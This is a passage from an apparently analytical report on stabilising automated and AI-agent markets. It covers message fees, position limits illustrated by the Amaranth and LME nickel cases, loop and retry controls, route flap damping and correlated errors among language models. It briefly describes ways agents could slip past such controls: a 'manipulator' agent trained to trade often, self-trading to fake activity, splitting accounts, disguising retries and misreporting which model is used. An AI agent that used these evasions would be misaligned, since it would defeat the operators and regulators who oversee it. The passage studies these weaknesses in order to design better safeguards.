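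Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, suggest that venues consider fees that rise with a trader's order-to-trade or cancellation ratio. They trained a cautious arbitrageur, a trend follower and a "manipulator" that earned a bonus for trading often, all on cryptocurrency prices. The manipulator had the fewest episodes of heavy losses, but its episodes lasted the longest. Their suggestion depends on further tests showing that such behaviour predicts lasting stress in real markets.

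The pilot gives little support for this fee. Its agents could not move prices, did not interact, and had no orders to cancel because they could only buy, sell or hold. An agent rewarded for trading often would tend to have a low order-to-trade ratio, and trading with itself to fake activity would lower that ratio further. The fee might apply to an agent that floods the order book with offers it does not intend to honour, but it would not apply to the manipulator in the experiment.

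### Choosing a charge

The first step is to calculate, from past records, what each owner would have paid in an ordinary month and in a turbulent one. In Milan, only seven firms averaged more than 100 orders per trade before the charge began. With so few, the operator can examine what each firm contributes before deciding whether to discourage its activity.

A ratio limit suits a venue where the problem is messages sent with no intention of trading. It should exempt orders that stand for a minimum time. It should also count only trades above a minimum size, or agents will make tiny trades to improve their ratios. Oslo ignored trades worth less than 500 kroner. The rate should keep applying however many messages a firm sends. Splitting activity among several agents doesn't lower an owner's ratio, which is an advantage over a cap on each agent. But a plain rate limit is needed to stop a flood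 from an agent that also trades a lot, because the agent's ratio can stay low. A million messages with 20,000 trades is only 50 messages per trade.

If every message costs the operator about the same, a flat fee close to that cost is simpler. The operator should publish the fee in advance, given the effects of uncertainty in Canada. The fee will also make useful messages more expensive, so the operator should monitor depth as well as spreads and be ready to exempt or pay the agents that supply liquidity.

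A transaction tax is mainly a way to raise money or discourage short holding periods. The French and Italian evidence gives little reason to expect it to calm a market, and it is a poor fit for a platform that only wants fewer messages, because it applies to trades rather than messages.

None of these charges can replace a halt or a cap. A program that sells every time the price falls, and completes every sale, places one order per trade, so it would pass any ratio limit and incur almost no message fees. A transaction tax would stop it only if its owner had programmed it to include the tax in its trading costs.

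## Capping size: position limits and concentration caps

A program that sells whenever the price falls can sell only as much as it holds. A position limit caps how much a participant can hold, and therefore the largest trade it can be forced to make. Regulators use these limits mostly in commodity futures, where a very large holder can also profit by making the goods scarce.

### What a very large holder can do

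In a corner, a trader buys most of the available goods along with futures contracts for more. The sellers of those contracts then have to buy the goods from the trader at the trader's price. A short squeeze can happen without anyone planning it. A trader with a short position has sold futures and loses money when the price rises. If the losses grow too large, the trader has to buy the contracts back, which pushes the price up and forces the next short holder to do the same. The third danger is forced unwinding, in which a large holder runs out of money for margin and moves the price against itself as it closes its position.

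The Hunt brothers, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, tried to corner the silver market and were forced to unwind their position. According to a review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, published by the London Metal Exchange (LME, 2023), the price of silver rose more than 700 per cent in a year as the brothers stockpiled it. The New York exchange COMEX then restricted buying on margin. In 1980 the price fell by half in four days. The brothers could not meet their margin calls and eventually went bankrupt.

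The review attributes that fall to the exchange's restriction. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Chicago in 1989, when the exchange ordered all traders to cut their soybean positions to no more than one million bushels. The Italian company Ferruzzi held contracts for 23 million, and prices fell five per cent in two days. A limit imposed after a position has grown can cause the unwinding it is meant to prevent.

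### How regulators set the number

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, sets position limits for 25 physical commodities. The strictest apply in the spot month, the period just before delivery, when it is easiest to corner the market. According to Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*, the spot-month limit cannot exceed 25 per cent of deliverable supply, the amount sellers could realistically deliver under the contract. If deliverable supply were 40 million bushels of corn, at 5,000 bushels a contract, the limit could be at most 2,000 contracts. The actual limit for corn, wheat and soybeans is lower, at 1,200 contracts, which the CFTC raised from 600, according to Neeley's *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* (2020).

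Nine farm contracts also have federal limits in other months. Mondaq (2020) gives the formula, which uses open interest, the number of contracts outstanding:

limit = 10% of the first 50,000 contracts + 2.5% of the rest

With open interest of 400,000, the limit is 5,000 + 8,750, or 13,750 contracts. The other 16 commodities, including natural gas, have federal limits only in the spot month. In later months an exchange can use an accountability level instead. Traders may cross that level, but the exchange can question a large holder and order it to reduce its position.

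The limits apply only to speculation. A farmer who sells futures on a growing crop can get an exemption, because a gain on the crop should offset a loss on the futures.

The CFTC makes traders combine their positions across accounts so that they can't avoid limits by splitting a position. *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures trade association FIA, lists three grounds for combining accounts: the trader controls the trading, owns at least ten per cent of the account or its holder, or holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies". An owner can leave out the positions of a company it partly owns if the two trade independently, which includes using separately developed trading systems. In July 2025 CFTC staff extended a concession that requires owners to report these exclusions only when asked. This reduces paperwork, but the regulator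 may not know which positions an owner has left out until it asks.

Private contracts are harder to count. A swap can pay out based on the price of gas without either side trading on an exchange. The American limits cover a swap only if its important terms are identical to those of a listed contract. FIA argues that this excludes a cash-settled swap when the matching futures contract requires delivery. CFTC staff informally took a broader view, and the commission never ruled on the industry's petition. In July 2026 the CFTC also dropped a reporting requirement for physical commodity swaps, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026).

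The European Union's limits cover fewer contracts because a 2021 amendment confined them to farm commodities and to other commodity contracts with average open interest of at least 300,000 lots. Britain has gone further by giving trading venues the power to set limits. Tunstead (2026) reported in *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* that the German energy company RWE wants the EU to do the same. A venue knows its own contracts well, but the next two cases involved positions that the venue could not see.

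### Amaranth moves its gas contracts

In 2006, Amaranth, an $8 billion hedge fund, traded natural gas on two exchanges. NYMEX had a spot-month limit and accountability levels, while ICE, which traded near-identical swaps, had no limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructs the fund's trading from both exchanges' records.

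Amaranth sometimes held 100,000 contracts for a single month, equal to five per cent of the gas the United States used in a year. NYMEX reviewed any position above 12,000 contracts, but it repeatedly raised the fund's accountability level. The choice of denominator was part of the problem. In June, the fund held 79 per cent of NYMEX futures for March 2008, but its share was only 39 per cent when the exchange also counted options and swaps.

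When NYMEX told Amaranth on August 8 to cut its short position in September gas, the fund shifted the risk first to October contracts and then to another exchange, ICE. Between August 7 and August 9, its September short on NYMEX fell from 53,979 contracts to 24,290, while its October short rose from 47,995 to 73,210. NYMEX objected to the larger October position too, so Amaranth cut both positions there and built them up on ICE. By August 29, its September short across the two exchanges was 104,707 contracts, up from about 71,000 in late July.

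Amaranth lost over $2 billion between late August and mid-September and had to liquidate its whole portfolio. The subcommittee's staff blamed Amaranth for inflating winter gas prices. They could not work out how much of the late-August fall in prices its selling had caused, because the price of physical gas was dropping as well.

Congress brought contracts like ICE's under CFTC supervision in 2008. In 2024 the CFTC fined a company $1.5 million, partly for exceeding a 2,000-contract limit on ICE, according to FIA. But the federal limit on natural gas still covers only the spot month, and much of Amaranth's position was in contracts many months from delivery. An exchange would still have to decide whether to act on positions in those later months.

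### London nickel in March 2022

Nickel on the London Metal Exchange (LME) rose from $27,080 a tonne to $101,365 within three trading days. Four traders each had a short position of 13,000 to 24,000 lots of six tonnes. The smallest position was nearly as large as the entire stock in the exchange's warehouses, which Home (2023), a Reuters columnist, puts at 80,088 tonnes.

A trader short 20,000 lots owes another $120 million in margin for every $1,000 rise in the price. As prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, short holders and their brokers began buying contracts back, and few traders would sell to them. On average, each lot bought raised the price by $7 in late February and by $99 on March 8. That morning the price doubled, although short holders bought back only about 1,400 lots. When the two main buyers stopped buying at $100,000, the price dropped by about a fifth in seven minutes.

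The exchange had seen only part of this. Of the ten largest short positions, two were entirely on the exchange, three were entirely private contracts, and five were a mixture, with an average of 52 per cent held privately. One was spread over 12 brokers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the exchange £9.2 million, and its *Final Notice* (2025) calls the interaction between private positions and the exchange the largest driver of the price swings. Partial information may have been worse than none. Home quotes the review's finding that a large position on the exchange gave managers the impression that it was the owner's whole position.

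Better visibility would not have been enough, however. Britain's position limits already covered private contracts, but the LME review found the limits too high to affect trading. For comparison, 25 per cent of the warehouse stock would have been about 3,300 lots, and the four traders held roughly four to seven times that. An American-style limit might still have exempted them, because at least part of their selling was apparently hedging. Some producers were hedging a lower grade of nickel, whose price did not rise with the exchange's, so gains on their metal did not offset their futures losses. The margin was due at once, so a designer should not assume that a hedger can always keep its position open.

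The LME suspended trading on March 8 and cancelled all of that day's trades. The High Court dismissed the claims that the investment firms Elliott and Jane Street brought over the cancellations, according to Mondaq's *FCA Fines London Metal Exchange in First Enforcement Action Against RIE*. Cancelling the trades spared short holders some $20 billion in margin calls, but it also took away the profits of traders whose selling near the top had helped to stop the rise. Those traders may be slower to sell during the next spike.

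In 2021 the LME considered collecting more data on private positions, but dropped the idea after members complained of duplication. It has required weekly reports since the crisis. Lawyers told Euronews (2022) that the LME's rules already let it ask about private positions and order cuts to them. The British government plans to make it easier for the FCA to order a trader to reduce a private position.

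### Whether limits make prices calmer

These cases show how large positions fail, but not whether limits reduce everyday volatility. While drafting earlier versions of its rule, the CFTC reviewed the research and found no consensus on whether limits work. The better studies mostly examine large traders instead of the limits themselves. *Speculators, Prices, and Market Volatility* (Brunetti, Büyükşahin and Harris, 2016) used data on American futures from 2005 to 2009 and found that changes in hedge funds' positions were associated with lower volatility in corn, crude oil and natural gas, which fits the view that these funds usually supply liquidity.

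That is evidence against assuming that large speculators destabilise markets. But the gas data include Amaranth's collapse, and an average over several years reveals little about a rare failure. Limits are also hard to study directly because regulators seldom change them. When they do, they change them for many traders at once, often because the market has grown, which itself affects volatility. Any corners that limits prevent are also missing from the data.

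### Forty accounts within the limit

Suppose a market has 100,000 contracts outstanding and no owner may hold more than two per cent of them. Forty unrelated owners each buy 2,000 contracts and let the same model decide when to sell. Every owner complies with the limit, but together they hold 80 per cent of the contracts.

Suppose also that selling 1,000 contracts lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, and that the model sells 300 contracts from each account for every one per cent fall. After a one per cent fall, one account's sales lower the price by a further 0.03 per cent, a gain of 0.03, which is harmless. But all 40 accounts together sell 12,000 contracts and lower the price by a further 1.2 per cent. The gain is then 1.2, so each fall triggers a larger one.

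Halving the cap to one per cent would bring the gain down to 0.6, but only until another 40 owners adopted the model. A cap on the model's combined share would still work however many owners adopted it. In this example, the gain reaches one when the model controls 67 per cent of the contracts. If liquidity halved in a crash, the gain would reach one at 33 per cent, so the combined cap should be below that. The calculation assumes that the price responds in proportion to sales and that nobody else sells in response to the fall.

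### Limits by owner, by model or by provider

| Limit on | What the supervisor has to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner | The legal owner of every account, its links to other owners, and its positions on and off every venue | Separate owners whose agents act alike |
| Each model | All of that, plus the model and version that chooses each account's trades | Different models that behave alike |
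| Each provider | All of that, plus the company that supplies the model, including through resellers | Owners who run a freely available model on their own computers |

Even the limit in the first row would require detailed reporting. Katten's *The LME's Consultation on OTC Position Reporting* describes an LME proposal that would have required members to report every private position, however small, with its beneficial owner. For a limit by model, the report would also have to name the model behind each position, which would be hard to verify. A venue can see positions but not which models are behind them, and a model provider can see its customers' requests but not everything they hold, so someone would have to combine their records. An owner whose trade was refused because its model's quota was full would also have a reason to name a different model.

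The American rule on identical strategies is a partial precedent, because it covers one person who holds or controls several accounts and would be hard to apply to 40 strangers who bought the same software. The requirement for separately developed trading systems may matter sooner, because two related companies that both trade through one model could struggle to show they are independent.

The Paris sugar market shows why a cap on each model provider might be worthwhile. In 1974 its largest broker, Nataf, held contracts for about 600 small clients that added up to 56 per cent of open interest, or under 0.1 per cent each on average. The price fell 21 per cent in 11 days, the broker could not pay its margin, and the market closed. No sensible limit on individual clients would have prevented this concentration. A model provider's outage or faulty update could also affect all its customers at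 once, although the comparison is imperfect because a provider, unlike a broker, does not owe its clients' margin.

### When the cap keeps out the buyer

A limit also restricts those who would trade against a runaway price. On August 29, 2006, the last day of trading in September gas, another hedge fund, Centaurus, kept the price fairly flat for most of the day by buying roughly as much as Amaranth sold. After Amaranth stopped, Centaurus bought nearly 13,000 more contracts in the last 45 minutes, which pushed the price up steeply.

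A strict limit on both exchanges would have restrained Amaranth as well as Centaurus. In the case of the 40 accounts, a limit on each owner stops only the buyer. The accounts first sell 12,000 contracts, but the limit would let a fund with enough money to buy them all take only 2,000. The market would need at least six such funds, each starting with no position. The nickel crisis suggests how costly the absence of such buyers can be, although position limits did not cause their absence in that case.

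A designer can soften this by letting a participant temporarily exceed its cap when it buys in a falling market or sells in a rising one, provided it has enough cash to survive a further move. The participant should then reduce the excess gradually, because forcing it to sell at once would restart the fall. The designer should also limit the excess, or a buyer who has misjudged the fall could become the next large holder forced to sell.

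## Keeping automated messages from looping or piling up

Position limits do not help with agents that only exchange messages, because these agents hold no positions. A message can keep circulating because every agent that receives it passes it on. Counters and labels attached to each message address this problem. Messages can also reach a service faster than it can process them, which requires rules on how often a sender may try and what a busy service should refuse.

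### Hop limits and copies

Every internet packet carries a hop limit, a counter also known as its time to live. The sending computer picks a starting value, commonly 64, and each router along the way subtracts one. The router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet and normally reports this to the sender. If two routers each treat the other as the next step towards some destination, a packet goes back and forth only until its counter runs out, whether or not either router detects the loop.

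A router normally sends out one packet for each one it receives, but an agent may send several. Suppose every recipient of a message forwards it to three others, and the hop limit is five. The total is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 messages

If each agent forwards a message to three others, a hop limit of ten still allows 88,573 messages, counting the original, so the number of copies needs a limit too. One way to set it is to give the original message 20 credits. Each copy uses one credit, and the forwarding agent divides the rest among the copies it sends. The first recipient uses three credits to send three copies, which carry the other 17 as six, six and five. However the agents forward the message, they can never make more than 20 copies in total, and no agent needs to know what the others are doing.

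### Relay stamps in email

Mail servers count a message's hops by its "Received" lines. Each server that handles the message adds one, and most servers refuse a message with too many. Bernstein (1997), in *Tools in the war on mail loops*, explains how his mail program, qmail, applies this and other checks. The limit has to be high enough to let ordinary mail through. Bernstein reports that some legitimate messages had 20 or more of these lines, while sendmail, another mail program, typically allowed 25 and qmail allowed 100. The count fails if a server on the route deletes the lines, which Cisco lists as a common cause of runaway loops.

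Bernstein calls hop counting a last resort, because a loop can do enormous damage before the limit stops it. In his example, a user sets each of three accounts to forward its mail to the other two. Each message becomes two, then four, then eight. With a limit of 50 hops, the sender would receive 2⁵⁰ error messages, about 1.1 quadrillion.

His remedy is a second stamp, "Delivered-To", which records each address that has forwarded the message. A forwarding program that finds its own address already on the list does not forward the message again. With three accounts, each chain is then limited to three forwardings, and the sender gets only a few error messages. If only one of the three hosts checks the list, messages still loop between the other two, but the total falls to a few hundred.

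Error messages need a separate rule because they are new messages without the old stamps, so their hop count restarts at zero. When qmail fails to deliver a message, it sends an error report to the sender. If that report also fails, qmail sends a second one to the local administrator, and if that fails, it sends no more reports.

### Auto-replies that answer each other

If two people on holiday both have out-of-office replies, a single message could start an endless exchange of notices. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, sets out rules to prevent this:

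- An automatic reply should have a label marking it as automatic, and programs should not answer messages with that label.
- A program should not send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the default.
- A reply should normally go to one recipient, so that copies don't multiply.
- The reply can have an empty return address, which gives error reports and other automatic answers nowhere to go.

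The seven-day rule works even if the other program follows none of these rules. The first program sends its notice, the second replies, and the first then sends it no more notices for a week. But the rule depends on recognising the sender, and Moore warns that email addresses are easy to forge.

### How retries keep a service overloaded

An agent that gets no reply to a request will usually send it again. This helps if the request was lost, but if the service is just slow, it now has two copies to process.

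*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of the problem in which a server can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. Senders repeat each unanswered request every four steps. A surge that lasts long enough leaves the server permanently overloaded, even after new requests fall back to 30 per step.

The tipping point is a queue of 140 requests, which the server needs four steps to work through. If a surge leaves a queue of 100, every sender gets an answer before repeating its request, and the spare capacity of five requests a step clears the queue in 20 steps. If the surge leaves 150, the wait is longer than four steps, so each new request arrives at least twice. Demand rises to 60 a step, the queue grows by 25 a step, and much of what the server processes is requests it has already answered.

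Retries also multiply when services call one another. Suppose a request passes through five layers of software to reach a database, and each layer tries a failing call three times in total. If the database stops responding, one user request becomes 243 (3⁵) calls to the database. Allowing retries at only one layer would reduce this to three.

Limiting retries per request may not be enough. In the model, even one retry per request would double demand to 60, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that a finite number of retries does not remove the problem. A retry budget works better because it limits retries as a share of all traffic. With a ten per cent budget, demand in the model could not exceed 33, which the server can handle. Across five layers, the same budget would turn one request into at most 1.6 calls on average.

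### Limiting, spacing and refusing requests

**Token buckets.** The usual way to enforce a rate limit is to give each agent a "bucket" of tokens. The bucket refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each message uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the operator refuses the message or makes it wait. The most an agent can send in *t* seconds is

bucket size + refill rate × t

A bucket that holds 20 tokens and refills at two a second lets an agent send 20 messages at once and at most 140 in the first minute. Many honest agents need such short bursts. But 100 agents with full buckets could send 2,000 messages at once, so the operator has to check the combined burst as well as the combined rate. An owner can't get past the limit by paying more, as they could with a fee per message.

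**Exponential backoff.** A sender doubles its wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight, up to a maximum. Over 60 steps, a sender that retries every four steps sends 15 retries, while one that starts with a four-step wait and doubles it sends four. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report that switching to exponential backoff removes the failure in their model. The sender should also carry a longer wait over to its next request. If every new request starts again at four steps and the queue takes longer than that, each request still adds a retry and demand stays at 60 or more.

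Jitter adds a random amount to each wait, as with the car chargers in Britain, so that agents that fail together don't all retry together. With backoff alone, if 1,000 agents lose their connection at the same moment and use the waits above, all of them retry after one second, again after three and again after seven. If each agent instead picks a random moment within an eight-second wait, about 125 return per second.

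**Load shedding.** An overloaded service can refuse requests immediately instead of letting the queue grow. In the model, a queue capped just below 140 would keep every wait under four steps. Rejected senders would keep trying, but the server would never process the same request twice, so it would recover once the surge ended. This assumes refusing a request takes almost no work. If the service has to read a long message before rejecting it, refusals can also use up its capacity.

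Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server handle new requests before retries. It can then answer all 30 new requests each step, so their senders have no reason to repeat them, and use the remaining capacity to clear the old retries. This removes the failure without making anyone wait longer between tries, but the server has to be able to tell retries from new requests. An agent that disguised its retries as new requests would have them handled ahead of other agents' retries.

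**The software circuit breaker.** This device shares its name with the trading halt, but it runs in the sender's own program and stops calls to one failing service. It has three states:

1. While closed, it lets calls through and counts failures.
2. If too many fail, say half of the last 20, it opens. For the next 30 seconds, every call fails immediately without reaching the service.
3. It then becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If that succeeds, it closes and normal calls resume. If not, it opens for another 30 seconds.

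The trial call gives a circuit breaker an advantage over a timed trading halt, which ends whether or not anything has improved. A badly chosen failure threshold can still cut off a working service. If one of a service's ten servers fails, about a tenth of calls fail, and a breaker that opens at that level would also block calls to the nine servers still working.

### Failures that outlast their cause

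In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) used one name, metastable failure, for overloads that continue after the original problem has gone. Such a failure needs a system running close enough to its limits to be vulnerable, a trigger that overloads it, and a feedback loop that keeps it overloaded. They regard the loop as the root cause because many different triggers can set off the same one. Brooker (2021), discussing the paper on his blog, did not consider this view controversial.

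Operators often accept the vulnerability because avoiding it costs more. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 per cent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database.

A study of hundreds of public incident reports identified 21 metastable failures. Over a decade, at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Engineers' errors, including hidden software bugs, accounted for about 45 per cent of the triggers, and about 35 per cent of the incidents involved a surge in load. In over 55 per cent of the incidents, engineers recovered by reducing the load directly. Many reports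 gave few details, so the classification involved some judgement. Companies also tend to publish reports only on serious incidents, and the study can't show how often services recover from overload unaided.

AWS had another such failure on October 20, 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a fault in an automated system deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in its Northern Virginia region shortly before midnight. Engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers relied on DynamoDB, and many of that system's leases on the servers expired during the outage. A server without a lease could not take new customer workloads.

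The manager began renewing all the leases at once, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout put another attempt in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., after trying other measures, engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault had been fixed, though the backlog slowed other systems for much of the day.

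AWS plans to test this recovery process and, in a related system, to limit incoming work based on queue length. Limiting incoming work is the more general remedy because an operator can do it without predicting the next trigger. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing formulas, simulations and test services to find the vulnerable conditions in advance.

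### Route flap damping

Internet operators learned from route flap damping that a penalty for unstable behaviour can fall on the wrong party. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. If a faulty link keeps going down and coming back, a route "flaps", and each change can spread to routers around the world. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) describes a way to ignore such routes temporarily, meant to reduce the routers' workload and prevent lasting oscillations without delaying the recovery of well-behaved routes.

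A router keeps a penalty score for each route. Pelsser (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, lists the default settings on Cisco's routers. A withdrawal adds 1,000 points, and a change to the route's details adds 500. The router suppresses the route when its score passes 2,000. The score halves every 15 minutes, and the router accepts the route again when it falls to 750. The length of the suppression in minutes is therefore

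15 × log₂(score ÷ 750)

Three quick withdrawals give a score of 3,000 and a suppression of 30 minutes, which seems reasonable for a link that keeps failing.

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping could also greatly delay the recovery of relatively stable routes. When a route fails, routers try the alternatives they know about, including some that depend on the same broken link, and each attempt produces another announcement. Suppose a neighbour sees three changes of path and then a withdrawal. The score is 3 × 500 + 1,000, or 2,500, so the neighbour suppresses the route for about 26 minutes, even though the link failed only once and may have been back within a minute.

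A network with more backup connections had more alternative routes to try, so the same fault could bring it a higher penalty. Pei, Massey and Zhang later found that damping worked as intended only for routes that flapped persistently. When a route flapped only a few times, the network took longer to settle.

Many operators switched damping off. RIPE, a forum for European network operators, had recommended it but advised against it in 2006, because the default settings could do more harm than good. It returned to the question after researchers tested higher thresholds on real routing data. RIPE published their results:

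| Score at which suppression starts | Address blocks suppressed at some point | Reduction in routing updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11.26% |
| 18,000 | 0.32% | 8.12% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 spared 85 per cent of the address blocks that would have been suppressed and kept 40 per cent of the reduction in updates. This was possible because a few very unstable routes caused a large share of the traffic. RIPE revised its advice in 2013 to allow damping with higher thresholds. It also considered asking manufacturers to raise the default to 6,000, but noted that this might surprise operators who relied on the old default.

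The original design counted messages about a route, which didn't reliably measure how often the route had failed. An agent platform could repeat the mistake by suspending any agent after a certain number of error reports about it. An agent with 1,000 clients would then be suspended after a single fault, while an agent with ten clients would keep running after the same fault. Counting separate faults, or the share of clients affected, would be fairer.

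### Loops between language-model agents

The rule against answering automatic messages doesn't work for agents whose job is to answer one another, and such agents do get stuck. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes two language-model agents that were asked to respond to each other's messages and kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (short pieces of text). An ordinary rate limit would not have stopped such a slow exchange. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 describes pairs of the model that, when left to talk freely, tended to drift into exchanging thanks and spiritual reflections. Each reply was a reasonable response to the one before, but neither agent had a task that could end.

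Frameworks for building agents mostly deal with this by counting. By 2025, LangGraph could stop a run after a set number of steps, and OpenAI's Agents SDK after a set number of turns. Microsoft's AutoGen let developers combine limits on messages, tokens and time. These limits are simple and reliable within one run, but an agent may start another agent with its own counter. If each agent has ten turns and can start a new agent on every turn, three levels of agents allow 1,110 turns (10 + 100 + 1,000). An agent should instead give each agent it starts part of its own remaining budget, as with the copy credits.

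Loops are harder to stop when the agents belong to different companies. Two widely used protocols are the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Their 2025 versions did not require a hop counter that followed a task from agent to agent. Developers could add one, but it would work only if every platform on the route enforced it.

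Loop detection can stop a run before it uses up its budget. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, checks for repeated tool calls and repeated text. Exact comparison takes little compute, but it misses two agents that keep rephrasing the same point, and it can wrongly stop an agent that is checking whether a long job has finished. A designer can also check for progress outside the conversation, such as a changed file, a passed test or a completed order, and stop the agents after a set number of turns without progress. The run should then go to a person or fail visibly, because an automatic restart would give the same loop a fresh budget.

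## Keeping agents from all acting alike

Forty accounts run by one model, as in the position-limit example, can all sell at once without communicating. Accounts that share a risk rule can do the same.

Persaud (2002), in *Liquidity Black Holes*, compares two imaginary markets. The first has only two traders, but whenever one wants to sell bonds the other wants to buy, so their trades don't move the price. The second has 10,000 traders who all want to sell at once, and the price has to fall a long way before any of them will buy. Because the larger market is much less liquid, Persaud concludes that liquidity depends on diversity rather than size.

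### Counting independent agents

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for lockstep. Suppose *N* agents make errors of the same typical size *s*, and each pair of agents has error correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is then s² × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N, whereas for independent agents it would be s²/N. The group is therefore worth only

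effective number of agents = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten agents with an error correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 7.12, or about 1.4, independent agents. A thousand such agents would be equivalent to less than 1.5, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the error correlation.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions about popular misconceptions. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They also let copies of one model bet on the answers in a simulated market. The market's accuracy was between 66 and 70 per cent with 5 to 40 agents, no better than a single agent's.

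Much of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one family of models, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. The choice of questions may have exaggerated the correlations, since models can pick up the same misconceptions from similar training text.

Shared actions matter more for stability than shared errors. If every agent sells on bad news, the price drops sharply even when selling is the correct decision. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell ten contracts, with either choice equally likely. Their net order is typically about 100 contracts if they act independently, but about 827 if their choices have a correlation of 0.68. Mixing models to lower the correlation to 0.40 would raise the effective number of independent agents from 1.5 to 2.5, but the typical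 net order would still be about 637 contracts, only 23 per cent smaller.

### How alike language models are

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

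*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in trading. Seven models responded to 64 market scenarios, and pairs of more capable models were more alike in trades that did not correct a wrong price. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but seven models form only 21 pairs, so the study could have missed a modest effect. With far more pairs, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company added two to seven percentage points to models' agreement on wrong answers.

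*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

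*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 small models that estimated quantities. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 after allowing for a few extreme questions. Asking one model the same question repeatedly averaged out its random variation but not the error it shared with the other models.

Models also make similar choices when there is no right answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covered 105 models and 96 categories, and in 28 of those categories a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the replies. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of texts. On its scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, pairs of 2024 models scored 0.056, pairs of 2026 models scored 0.178, and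 pairs of human readers scored about 0.04. The 2026 figure is still low, so similarity depends heavily on the task, and a platform needs to measure it on its own agents' decisions.

### How rules can make banks alike

Regulation can also make agents more alike. Many banks limit their value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank sets this limit at $10 million for one day in a hundred, it can hold about $430 million of an asset whose daily price changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%. If volatility doubles, it can hold only $215 million and has to sell the rest.

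One bank may easily find buyers. But if ten banks have the same holding and the same limit, they all have to sell at once, for a total of $2.15 billion. Their sales push the price down and volatility up, which tightens every bank's limit again.

*An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) made this argument against proposed international rules that would let banks use such models to calculate their required capital. In calm markets, the decisions of different traders roughly cancel out. In a crisis, traders with similar risk models act alike, and the models don't account for this because they treat volatility as something a bank's own actions can't change. The limits also constrain banks that would otherwise have bought. In simulations the paper cites, such rules made prices fall further and take longer to recover.

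Their main example is October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and many had placed orders to sell automatically if the dollar fell. No capital rule made them choose that trade, so the episode shows the danger of many firms holding similar positions rather than the effect of regulation.

### Safer banks in a riskier system

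Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) showed in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that what is safest for each bank can be worst for the system. An example with two banks and two assets illustrates the conflict.

Over a year, each asset has an eight per cent chance of losing 15 per cent of its value and a two per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. Otherwise it loses nothing. The two assets' losses are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than ten per cent of what it holds.

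A bank that holds only one asset fails if that asset loses either 15 or 40 per cent of its value. A bank that splits its holdings equally between two assets survives if only one of them loses 15 per cent, because its overall loss is 7.5 per cent. It fails if either asset loses 40 per cent or if both lose 15 per cent.

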